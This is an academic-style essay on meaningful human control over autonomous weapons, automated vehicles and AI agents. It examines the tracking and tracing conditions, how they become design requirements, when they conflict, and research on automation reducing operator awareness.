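# Trade-offs between tracking and tracing requirements in the design of human control

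## Tracking, tracing and the design requirements derived from them

People have meaningful human control over an autonomous system when their control is good enough to keep them morally responsible for what the system does. The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers now apply it to automated cars and to AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction). The most influential philosophical account sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to change as the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts change. Tracing requires a system's actions to lead back to at least one person who understands, or can understand, both the system and their own responsibility for it. To build a system that meets these conditions, designers first have to turn them into design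 requirements, which are specific, checkable demands on the system, its surroundings or the people who run it.

### Why control had to be "meaningful"

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some critics object that such weapons cannot make the distinctions the laws of war require, such as between civilians and combatants. Others hold that it is wrong to give a machine power over life and death, however well it performs. Most of the later theory builds on a third objection, which concerns who is responsible for the harm these weapons cause. Suppose a drone picks its own target and kills civilians by mistake. The programmers did not choose the target, the commander may have had no way to foresee the choice, and blaming the drone makes little sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no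 person can fairly be held responsible.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes two worries in this argument, whether anybody is responsible at all and whether we can find out who is. When hundreds of people have contributed to a system, one of them may well be responsible even though nobody can say which. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, but Veluwenkamp points out that even without such gaps, it matters that the right person has the kind of control that responsibility presupposes.

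Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, proposed an early version of the remedy, a positive obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. The phrase then spread without the words "individual attacks", and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in 2014 that people were reading it variously as control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over each attack. Diplomats have still not settled the matter. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. The parties instead gave a group of experts 2027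 and 2028 to work out an instrument whose legal force is still undecided.

The adjective "meaningful" responds to an older proposal, keeping a human "in the loop", that required too little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* gives the usual objection that a person supervising a system whose pace and scale far exceed human capacity is present without being effective. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, cite someone whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They add that even a person who makes a real causal difference can lack control if that person does not understand what the system can do or cannot respond properly under the circumstances. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well as a causal contribution, so holding such a person responsible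 would be unfair and might fail in court.

### Tracking

Policy-makers and engineers lacked a theory of what "meaningful human control" meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based one on work from the debate about free will. In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are morally responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, and that they can have this control even if the action has ordinary physical and psychological causes. This matters for machines because, if responsibility required a special power to escape causes, handing any decision to a machine would end it. Guidance control depends instead on the process that leads to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism. The mechanism must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own.

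In Veluwenkamp's summary, a mechanism responds to reasons if it leads the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in some. The mechanism of an agoraphobic who sees that somebody in the street needs help and accepts that he ought to go out, but cannot bring himself to do it, does not meet this condition. The 2018 account widened the mechanism to cover people acting through an autonomous system. The process that leads to the outcome then includes the system, its interface and its operator (the person who uses or supervises the system while it is running), so all three together have to respond to human reasons.

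To say what "respond" means, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a true belief with good support is not yet knowledge. The belief must also track the fact, so that the person would not hold it if the fact were otherwise. Statements of this kind are subjunctive conditionals: they describe what would happen in situations that may never arise. Take a program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It tracks wolves if both of these hold:

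- If the animal were a wolf, on snow or on grass, the program would label it a wolf.
- If the animal were not a wolf, on snow or on grass, the program would not label it a wolf.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a program that sorted new pictures of wolves and huskies without a mistake. But most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program had learned to detect the snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A good record therefore does not establish tracking, because it covers only the cases that have come up. This does not rule out statistical systems, but people have to decide how reliable a system's responses must be for its purpose.

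The system must track the relevant moral reasons as well as the facts. A commander has reason to call off an attack if there are children at the target, but may have reason to go ahead if the people there turn out to be young men carrying explosives. If the facts differed in this way, the commander's reasons would differ, and so should the weapon's behaviour.

The word "reasons" is ambiguous, as Veluwenkamp points out. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on, rightly or wrongly, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because drug addicts respond to what motivates them, and the theory of guidance control is meant to explain why they still lack control. The 2018 account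 is hard to reconcile with this reading. In one of its cases, a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the laws of war, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count tracking as satisfied because the weapon responds to the commander's own bad reasons. For designers, the normative reading is the better guide, because a car should not track its driver's mistaken belief that the crossing is empty.

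### Tracing

Fischer and Ravizza's other requirement, that the mechanism be the person's own, rules out people who act under brainwashing or manipulation, because the reasons they respond to, however well, are somebody else's. People own a mechanism when they have taken responsibility for it. This means they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to those effects, and they hold both views on good evidence. For example, people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin know that they have relied on chance, so they cannot blame the coin for the outcome.

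People can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may be incapable of control when they crash and still be to blame, because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Philosophers call this tracing, and they had mostly applied it to one person at two moments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to many people with machines between them. Pilots should check before take-off that the collision-avoidance system will let them do what duty requires, and a pilot who skips the check may be responsible for a crash that nobody in the cockpit could then prevent. But pilots also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and one of these people may be responsible if the pilot did everything right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers are therefore obliged to keep such checks possible.

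The tracing condition that results has two limbs. At least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and because of the role they occupy.

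One person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition at the same time, which is harder than it looks. Suppose the programmers know exactly where a weapon fails but assume that commanders will take care of the moral decisions. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The organisation has all the necessary knowledge but still has a responsibility gap. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe the civilian version, in which a carmaker that knows the limits of its driving system passes responsibility to the driver through terms and conditions, and the driver accepts the responsibility but misjudges the car.

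Tracing helps to prevent accidents as well as to identify someone to blame for them, because a person who knows what the system can do and that they will have to answer for it has the means and the motive to prevent harm. Since tracing depends on this knowledge, a legal duty alone does not secure it. A general formally obliged to assess an autonomous weapon would have to weigh, among other things, its accuracy, its software security, its ability to comply with the law in the particular battlespace and the training of its operators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all this merely because a procedure requires it.

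### Necessary, met by degree, and not tied to the operator

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as each necessary for meaningful human control, so a surplus on one does not make up for the absence of the other. However efficient a system is, it is outside such control if it fails to track, and they compare it to a person acting under a phobia or a potent drug. They compare a system that fails on tracing, however intelligent and responsive, to a case of brainwashing. A system can meet both conditions and still not be good, as the case of the unlawful attack shows.

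Both conditions can also be met to different degrees. The 2018 account already required responsiveness to reasons on "a sufficient number of occasions". Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further and use tracking and tracing to assess how far a system is under meaningful human control. For tracing, *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes an "evaluation cascade", devised by Calvert and colleagues, in which assessors use a six-point scale to rate aspects that include how far operational control is exerted, how far a human agent is involved, and how well that person can understand and use the system and understand their moral responsibility for it. The scores are subjective, and the distance from 2 to 3 need not equal the distance from 4 to 5, but they allow comparisons that a yes-or-no judgement would not. A condition can be both necessary and met by degree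 if somebody sets how much of it is enough, but the definitions leave that level open.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires the relevant person to be the operator. Tracking requires only that the reasons be human ones, and these may belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. Tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain of design and use. In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro and others had insisted that a human decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject that as a general requirement. They accept that control can work at a distance, through planning and procedure, but doubt that existing military procedures suffice. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) observe in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that responsibility and control on the road may lie with the government,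 regulators, manufacturers and the driver at the same time.

A system may therefore track one person's reasons while its actions trace back to another person. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* proposes a stricter requirement, that designers make sure a system never responds to the reasons of people who are not capable, knowledgeable and aware of their role as controllers. It then raises the difficult case of a pedestrian at a zebra crossing, who influences what an automated car does without any training for that role.

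Veluwenkamp doubts that tracking can be used to determine who is responsible. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that reasons are agent-neutral, so a reason for the operator is equally a reason for the designer. A car that tracks such a reason does not track any particular person's reason. The solution he finds most plausible is to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. A supervisor, for example, has a reason to make time for their own students, and an AI agent that tracks this reason tracks the supervisor's. This reply works when the reasons belong to an identifiable person in an identifiable role. It is weaker when they belong to society at large, and in those cases Veluwenkamp's proposal relies entirely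 on tracing to find someone answerable.

### Proximal and distal reasons

If the reasons may belong to so many people, a designer needs a way to sort them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place them on a scale according to how closely they bear on what the system does. Proximal reasons lie close to a single action, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons, such as plans, laws and social values, are more general and remote. A driver's intention to leave the motorway, her wish to get home and her wish for an early night before a working day may all explain why her car steers right. The scale is continuous, and only relative position counts. A rover on Mars that responds to a steering command from Earth after about fourteen minutes is still responding to a proximal reason.

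A system can track a driver's proximal reasons well while tracking his more distal reasons badly. In 2016 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot engaged drove into a lorry that was crossing the road, and its driver died. The car was responsive to his proximal reasons, since it would have slowed had he braked, but it did not respond to his more distal aim of arriving safely. It failed to detect the lorry. It also had no way of noticing that he was not going to intervene, so it did not slow down and pull over on its own. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control, and that better automation can improve tracking.

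Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is sensible on its own, because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. The agent has failed to track her commitment to mentoring, which is a distal reason.

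When reasons conflict, somebody must decide which prevail. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a rule under which a vehicle responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their fictional example, Lucy steers by hand through thick fog. She keeps control until the car swerves around a wreck she has not seen, because her proximal intention to drive straight on conflicts with her more distal plan to get home safely. They offer the rule only as an illustration. A different policy could favour the driver's freedom, and they leave that choice to public debate.

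### From values to requirements

To work out what an engineer should build, writers on meaningful human control draw on "design for values", a family of methods for taking moral values into account when designing technology. One of its tools is the values hierarchy, which Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013 and restates in *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024). A values hierarchy links general values to norms, and norms to design requirements. Designers work down the hierarchy by specifying what a value demands in a particular context, and up it by asking what each requirement is for. The downward steps are not deductions, because they take knowledge of the context and depend on how the designer understands the value. In van de Poel's example, an e-health app that protects privacy as secrecy collects as little data as it can, while one that protects privacy as control needs an interface where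 users choose what to share.

For an automated vehicle under the eye of a human supervisor, one short branch for each condition might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Level | Branch for tracking | Branch for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Safety | Accountability |
| Norm | The vehicle yields to vulnerable road users | The supervisor knows the system's limits |
| Design requirements | At 30 km/h the vehicle detects a pedestrian or cyclist in its path from at least 15 metres away, by day and by night, and stops before reaching them | Before a first shift the supervisor passes a test on the conditions that the vehicle cannot handle; a display warns the supervisor when such conditions are near |

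The 15 metres are the stopping distance at 30 km/h plus a margin of 5 metres. A vehicle at speed *v* that reacts in time *t* and then brakes with deceleration *a* travels *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before it stops. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres. At 50 km/h it is 23 metres, so the same norm leads to a different requirement on a faster road. Engineers can base a test on Nozick's conditionals by running the same crossing with and without a person on it, varying the light, the weather and the clothing. The vehicle should brake whenever someone is there and should not brake when the road is empty. If it passes only in daylight, it may be tracking something other than people, as the wolf program tracked snow.

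A tracking requirement can apply to the vehicle's environment rather than the vehicle itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful human control if it had its own lane.

For tracing, the designer has chosen the operator as the person to whom the vehicle's actions trace back, though the definition allows other choices, such as an engineer at the manufacturer. The test and the display depend on a clear account of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work, because a supervisor can learn the system's limits only if somebody has established them. The current branch covers only the technical part of tracing. A supervisor might know every limit of the vehicle and still believe that the company will answer for any crash. The moral part needs its own norm, perhaps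 "the supervisor knows what they answer for", and matching training. Signed terms of employment would not show that the supervisor meets this norm.

Much in these branches is open to dispute, and the hierarchy makes it easier to locate each disagreement. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) recommends the hierarchy for this reason, as a structure for focused debate. One critic may accept the value of safety but doubt that yielding is enough to secure it, while another may accept the norm of yielding but think 15 metres is not enough. But each branch is derived separately from its own value, so a designer can complete both carefully and still find that their requirements conflict.

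## What it means for two design requirements to conflict

A lighter car uses less energy over the same distance, but keeping it light makes it harder to fit airbags and anti-lock brakes. In this example from Van de Poel, designers want both safety and sustainability but would build a different car for each. Requirements can still conflict in this way when people agree on general principles. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, find substantial overlap between published sets of AI principles, but they regard agreement as only a starting point and want more attention to the tensions between principles.

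### A definition

In 2011 van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers defined a value conflict by three conditions:

- Somebody has to choose between at least two options, and at least two values are relevant to the choice.
- At least two of these values, each taken alone, would make a different option the best.
- No single value trumps the others. One value trumps another if any gain in it, however small, outweighs any loss in the other, however large.

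Two design requirements conflict in the same sense when no available design is among the best for both. The best designs for a pass-or-fail requirement are all those that pass, and the best for a requirement that can be met to different degrees are those that meet it most fully. The third condition holds for tracking and tracing because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat each as necessary.

Under this definition, whether two requirements conflict depends on which designs are available, so a new design can end the conflict even if the requirements stay the same. The definition also concerns a choice between designs rather than between actions. Lucy's car in the fog already exists, and the only question is whether it should drive on or swerve. A city that is still deciding which vehicle to buy can also change what the vehicle will be able to do and who will understand it. *Designing Value-Aligned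 Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) deals with conflicts that can arise both on the road and during design. It proposes a formal model in which values are goals that limit what a vehicle may do, given what it believes about its surroundings.

### Logic, technology and resources

The vehicle in the earlier example detects a pedestrian from 15 metres away and, at 30 km/h, stops in about 10 metres. Suppose its designers decide that tracing requires a remote supervisor to confirm every emergency stop, and that confirmation takes one second. The vehicle travels another 8.3 metres in that second, so it needs about 18 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. If no available vehicle can detect people from further away, no design meets both requirements.

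This conflict comes from the limits of current technology. A sensor that detected pedestrians from 20 metres away would end it. Lowering the speed to 25 km/h would also end it, because the vehicle would need only about 14 metres to stop even with the delay, but passengers' journeys would take longer. A lighter airbag would similarly ease the car designers' problem with weight.

When two requirements logically contradict each other, better technology cannot resolve the conflict, and somebody has to change one of them. For example, no AI agent can act without prior approval and also have a person approve each action beforehand. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a research-group leader has an agent that handles dozens of messages and appointments an hour. If she reviewed each one properly, the agent would only be preparing decisions for her, and she would lose the time she hoped to save.

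Other requirements are compatible in principle but compete for money, time or attention. "Safety costs money" is the first example in TU Delft's *Value conflicts*, a page from a course on design for values. A bus company might afford better sensors or longer training for supervisors, but not both. Attention can be harder to supply than equipment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who expects autonomous weapons to add to the demands on a general's "already taxed mental capacity". The more circumstances a weapon can respond to, the more the general has to understand. More staff would help only up to a point, because one person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition.

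### Disputes about whose reasons count

People can also disagree about a design without any conflict between tracking and tracing. Van de Poel separates conflicts between values from conflicts between stakeholders, who may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, how to define it, or how to specify it for the task. Many disputes about automated vehicles are conflicts between stakeholders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should always obey the traffic rules set by public authorities and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. A driver who thinks the car should follow his own reading will rank the available cars differently from someone who accepts their suggestion, even if both consider only tracking.

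A dispute is about tracking alone if it would remain when all the designs did equally well on tracing. Such a dispute still affects whether tracking and tracing conflict, because how well a car tracks the relevant reasons depends on which reasons are relevant. If only the driver's wishes counted, an ordinary car might be the best on both conditions, and there would be no conflict. A more automated car may track better because the reasons of pedestrians, legislators and other road users also count.

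The remedies also differ, because a better sensor does not settle whose reasons should prevail. Negotiation may settle that, but van de Poel warns that the resulting compromise can reflect the views of the most powerful and neglect marginalised groups and future generations.

### Respecifying a norm

Designers can remove some conflicts by going back up the values hierarchy and specifying a norm differently, which Van de Poel calls respecification. This works because the same value usually has several adequate specifications, some of which lead to compatible requirements. In the braking example, the designers derived the confirmation requirement from the norm that the supervisor controls each emergency stop. They could replace this with the norm that the supervisor knows when the vehicle will brake on its own and accepts responsibility for putting it on the road. The new norm also serves accountability,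 but it leads to a requirement for training before the shift instead of a confirmation step that delays braking for the pedestrian.

Baum and colleagues do something similar for AI agents. Their research-group leader would set the agent's purposes and limits in advance and specify when it must hand a decision back to her. She would later inspect what it did and revise her instructions. She no longer approves each action, so her oversight no longer contradicts the agent's independence.

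A definition can create a conflict, just as a norm can. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) show this in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, using Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons. Sparrow assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they control it, and that control requires direct causal influence. An autonomous weapon leaves no room for direct influence, so on this definition responsibility and autonomy are logically incompatible. In 2019, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposed another definition, on which a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and the outcome would not occur without that order. On this definition, a commander can control what an autonomous weapon does even though nobody steers it.

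Choosing convenient definitions would make it too easy to remove every conflict. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven propose asking what function a concept ought to serve and preferring the definition that serves it best. If the function of "control" here is to make it fair to hold somebody responsible, Himmelreich's definition serves that function only partly. A commander could give effective orders without understanding what the weapon may do to bystanders, and tracing would still fail.

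Respecifying a norm needs a similar check. A company that replaced "the supervisor knows what they answer for" with "the supervisor has signed the terms of employment" would remove a conflict by giving up accountability. Van de Poel also discusses biofuels, a case that is harder to judge. Fuel from food crops reduces greenhouse gas emissions but raises food prices. He suggests changing the norm from "biofuels must not compete with food production" to "biofuels should compete with food production as little as possible", which would permit newer fuels that compete much less. That may be a sensible compromise, but people who cannot afford food could fairly object that it lowers the standard they care about.

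### The argument that better tracking weakens tracing

None of this shows that tracking and tracing must conflict. The case for thinking that they do so systematically, because of what autonomy does to the people in charge, has four steps:

1. To respond to more reasons in more situations, a system has to act without its operator.
2. When a system acts without its operator, the operator becomes less aware of what it is doing and understands it less well.
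3. Tracing needs a person who has that awareness and understanding.
4. So better tracking weakens tracing.

Aviation gives some support to the first premise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe collision-avoidance systems that steer an aircraft to safety and coordinate rapidly with other aircraft nearby. Pilots can override these systems but by default defer to them in split-second emergencies. The premise does not hold everywhere, though. Tracking also depends on the operator and the interface, so a warning that reaches a distracted driver in time improves tracking and leaves the driver in charge. A separate lane for cyclists may do the same. The premise is most plausible where no human is present or could respond quickly enough.

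Only evidence about real operators can settle the second premise. The premise has a moral side as well as a technical one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite several writers who argue that people who depend on computers for their decisions may come to feel less responsible for the consequences. If so, automation could weaken both kinds of understanding that tracing requires of the same person.

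The third premise conflates two kinds of knowledge. Tracing requires somebody to understand the system's abilities and effects, but not to know what it is doing at the moment. An engineer asleep at home may understand a car's limits well without knowing anything about the junction it is approaching. Knowing what the system is doing at the moment matters for people whose job is to intervene, such as a supervisor who has to take over the steering.

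Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The first two are about the operator, whereas the third says only that tracing needs *a* person. To see the gap, let *u* be how well a given person understands the system and *m* how well they understand their own responsibility for it. Since one person must have both, that person's suitability is limited by the lower of the two. And since one suitable person is enough, tracing is as strong as the best-placed person makes it:

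tracing = the maximum, over all people involved, of min(*u*, *m*)

Suppose an operator and an engineer at the manufacturer each score 8 out of 10 for both. Automation then reduces the operator's understanding of the system to 3. Tracing stays at 8, because the engineer still qualifies. If the engineer scored 6 instead, tracing would fall to 6. It would fall to 3 only if nobody else were better placed than the operator. Step 4 therefore requires a further premise, that nobody other than the operator can supply the understanding that tracing requires.

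The definition of tracing accepts a suitable person anywhere in the chain of design and use, so that person need not be the operator. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the condition to scientific research, so that "one or more scientists" must be able to trace how a model or other scientific item works. Those who, like Asaro, want a human decision on each attack have a reason to look only at the operator, but they are adding a requirement that is not part of tracing. Whether a particular company or army has a suitable person other than the operator is a factual question.

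Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the argument's conclusion, claiming that higher levels of autonomy "can and should be combined with human control and responsibility". To achieve this, they want designers to shape social and institutional practices as well as the machine and its environment. For a car with assisted cruise control, that means finding out when drivers are in practice able and motivated to do their part, and changing training and licensing where they are not. They think highly autonomous weapons might one day remain under meaningful human control if the technology and the institutions improve and armies restrict the weapons to suitable operations. This possibility is enough to deny a logical conflict between tracking and tracing, but it leaves open how often the two will conflict because of poor technology or scarce resources.

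In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful about combining the two. They argue that meaningful human control holds back the military use of more autonomous robots because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", modelled on the military practice of mission command, in which leaders state their intent, the risk they will accept and the outcome they want, and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it.

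This is a good objection to proposals that require control over every action, but it largely does not apply to the 2018 account, which already allows control at a distance. A commander's intent is a distal reason, and a robot that acted on it would be tracking that reason. The proposal also faces the same difficulty about understanding, because mission command depends on trust and shared understanding between leaders and subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues consider whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several of them they answer "Yes and No".

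### Three designs and their scores

In a hypothetical example, a city has to choose one of three minibus designs and scores each from 0 to 10 on tracking and on tracing. The scores are fictional.

| Design | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving with warnings | 4 | 9 |
| Supervised automation | 7 | 4 |
| Driverless operation everywhere | 9 | 2 |

In the first design, a human drives and the minibus only warns of hazards. The minibus responds late or not at all when the driver misses a warning, but the driver knows the vehicle well and knows who will have to answer for a crash. In the second, the minibus drives itself while a supervisor on board watches and takes over when necessary. It responds to more hazards, but the supervisor has little to do and gradually becomes less familiar with how it behaves. In the third, the minibus drives on every street and in all weather without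 a supervisor. It responds to the most reasons in the most situations, but hardly anybody knows how it will behave in all of them or regards the outcome as their own responsibility.

The two requirements conflict because the city would choose driverless operation if it considered only tracking, but manual driving if it considered only tracing.

Before weighing tracking against tracing, the city can check for dominated designs. One design dominates another if it scores higher on at least one criterion and no lower on the others. Each step down the table raises tracking and lowers tracing, so none of the three designs is dominated. Supervised automation is best on neither condition, but neither of the other designs matches it on both. It would dominate a fourth design that scored 6 and 3, so the city could drop that design without deciding whether tracking or tracing matters more.

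This check uses only the order of the scores, so it does not matter whether the distance from 2 to 4 equals the distance from 7 to 9. But it cannot settle a conflict, because when no design is best on both conditions, at least two designs remain undominated. The city then needs another rule, such as a minimum level or a set of weights, to choose between them.

*Engineering and Social Responsibility* (van de Poel, Taebi and de Wildt 2020) shows the same pattern in a real engineering choice, reproducing an assessment of three future nuclear reactors on safety, security, sustainability and economic viability. A pebble-bed reactor does best on everything except sustainability, where it does worst and a molten salt reactor does best. A gas-cooled fast reactor is best on nothing, and the molten salt reactor would dominate it if the assessors ignored cost. The city should be careful about discarding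 a minibus on tracking and tracing alone, since the minibus might no longer be dominated once a third criterion such as cost is included.

Checking for dominance also assumes that more of each value is always better. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* reports two of van de Poel's objections to this assumption, that designers sometimes aim for a specific target instead of a maximum, and that the desirable amount of one value can depend on the amount of another. The second objection matters for tracing because the more a minibus does on its own, the more somebody has to understand. A level of tracing that would be enough for a manually driven vehicle may therefore be too low for a driverless one.

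The low tracing score for driverless operation also depends on the assumption that the company has trained nobody outside the vehicle to understand the minibus and answer for it. If the company gave an engineer that knowledge and responsibility, the score could rise above 2 with no change to the minibus. The size of the increase would depend on whether one person can understand a vehicle that runs on every street and in all weather.

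## More automation and less operator awareness

The second premise of the argument that better tracking weakens tracing is that operators become less aware of what a system is doing, and understand it less well, when it acts without them. Psychologists were studying how automation affects operators decades before anyone wrote about meaningful human control. Most of the evidence concerns awareness, which researchers have assessed by recording where people look, asking them what is going on, and measuring how they react when something goes wrong.

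### From acting to monitoring

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem for industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers who distrust operators automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers could not automate. The operator usually has to monitor the automation and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

Moving operators from acting to watching does not immediately harm tracing, because someone who has run a plant by hand for years still knows how it behaves when the automation arrives. But Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback, and that they need to use it often to recall it efficiently. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual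 operators, which later generations would not have. This loss affects the technical part of tracing, the understanding of what the system can do, and may not become apparent until the former manual operators retire.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, held that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

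Operators whose attention drifts lose situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Drifting attention does not in itself damage the general understanding that tracing requires. A driver may know that the car sometimes fails to detect lorries, but that does not help if the driver has not seen the lorry either. Drivers distracted by a phone may still be responsible because they chose to pick it up, much as drunk drivers are responsible for an earlier choice. This reasoning works less well for somebody who stops noticing after an hour of watching, since no effort of will would have prevented it.

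Situation awareness also takes time to rebuild. Bainbridge described manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Manual skill may have decayed as well. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, whereas inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Bainbridge warned that experienced operators may perform like inexperienced ones after a long period of monitoring. They may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than usual from an operator whose skill may have declined. A late or clumsy takeover results from the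 earlier losses and doesn't reduce the operator's understanding further, but it is the point at which those losses can hurt somebody.

Operator awareness declines faster when the automation performs well, because operators stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The result is overreliance, or trusting a system more than its abilities justify. Overreliance directly damages the technical part of tracing, because the operator holds a false belief about what the system can do. Experience does little to correct that belief, because most operators have never experienced a rare failure. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

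### The sense of agency

Automation may also affect the moral part of tracing by weakening people's sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action and its effects. People can lose this feeling even while watching closely. Psychologists measure it by asking people how much control they felt. They also measure it indirectly through intentional binding, in which people tend to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were. In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues gave participants a simulated aircraft supervision task with varying amounts of automation. As automation increased, participants reported less control and the binding effect weakened.

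Feeling "I did not do that" does not imply "nobody should blame me", though people may easily move from one to the other. A ship's captain asleep in his cabin does not feel that he is steering, but he knows he will have to answer for what the officer on watch does. The moral part of tracing requires only this knowledge. If supervisors have a weak sense of agency, a company therefore has reason to check whether they know what they answer for, but the weak sense of agency does not show that they have forgotten.

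### Experiments on the degree of automation

Bainbridge based her argument on older studies and cases and ran no experiment of her own. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris compared several levels of automation in the laboratory. At higher levels, participants had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over manually. Intermediate levels seemed to be the best compromise.

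Later experiments gave mixed results. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis, which they recall in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"). They were testing what they call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. The hypothesis is that a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but leaves people less aware and makes their performance worse when it fails.

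To compare systems as different as cockpits and process plants, the researchers divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital system, for example, might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work within a stage or takes over later stages. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 when the rankings agree on every pair of conditions, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and about 0 when there is no tendency either way.

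| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction that the hypothesis predicts, but the eleven studies of awareness had mixed results. Five found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it rose. The method also counted only whether a difference was statistically significant, so the figures show how consistent the trend is but not how much awareness people lost. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies.

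The researchers then looked separately at six studies in which the more automated system moved from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so those who no longer choose are more vulnerable when the automation fails. The argument about tracing concerns this kind of automation, since a system that acts without its operator has to choose actions. But the −0.90 comes from only two studies, because the other four did not measure manual performance after a failure. The researchers also made the comparison after seeing the data.

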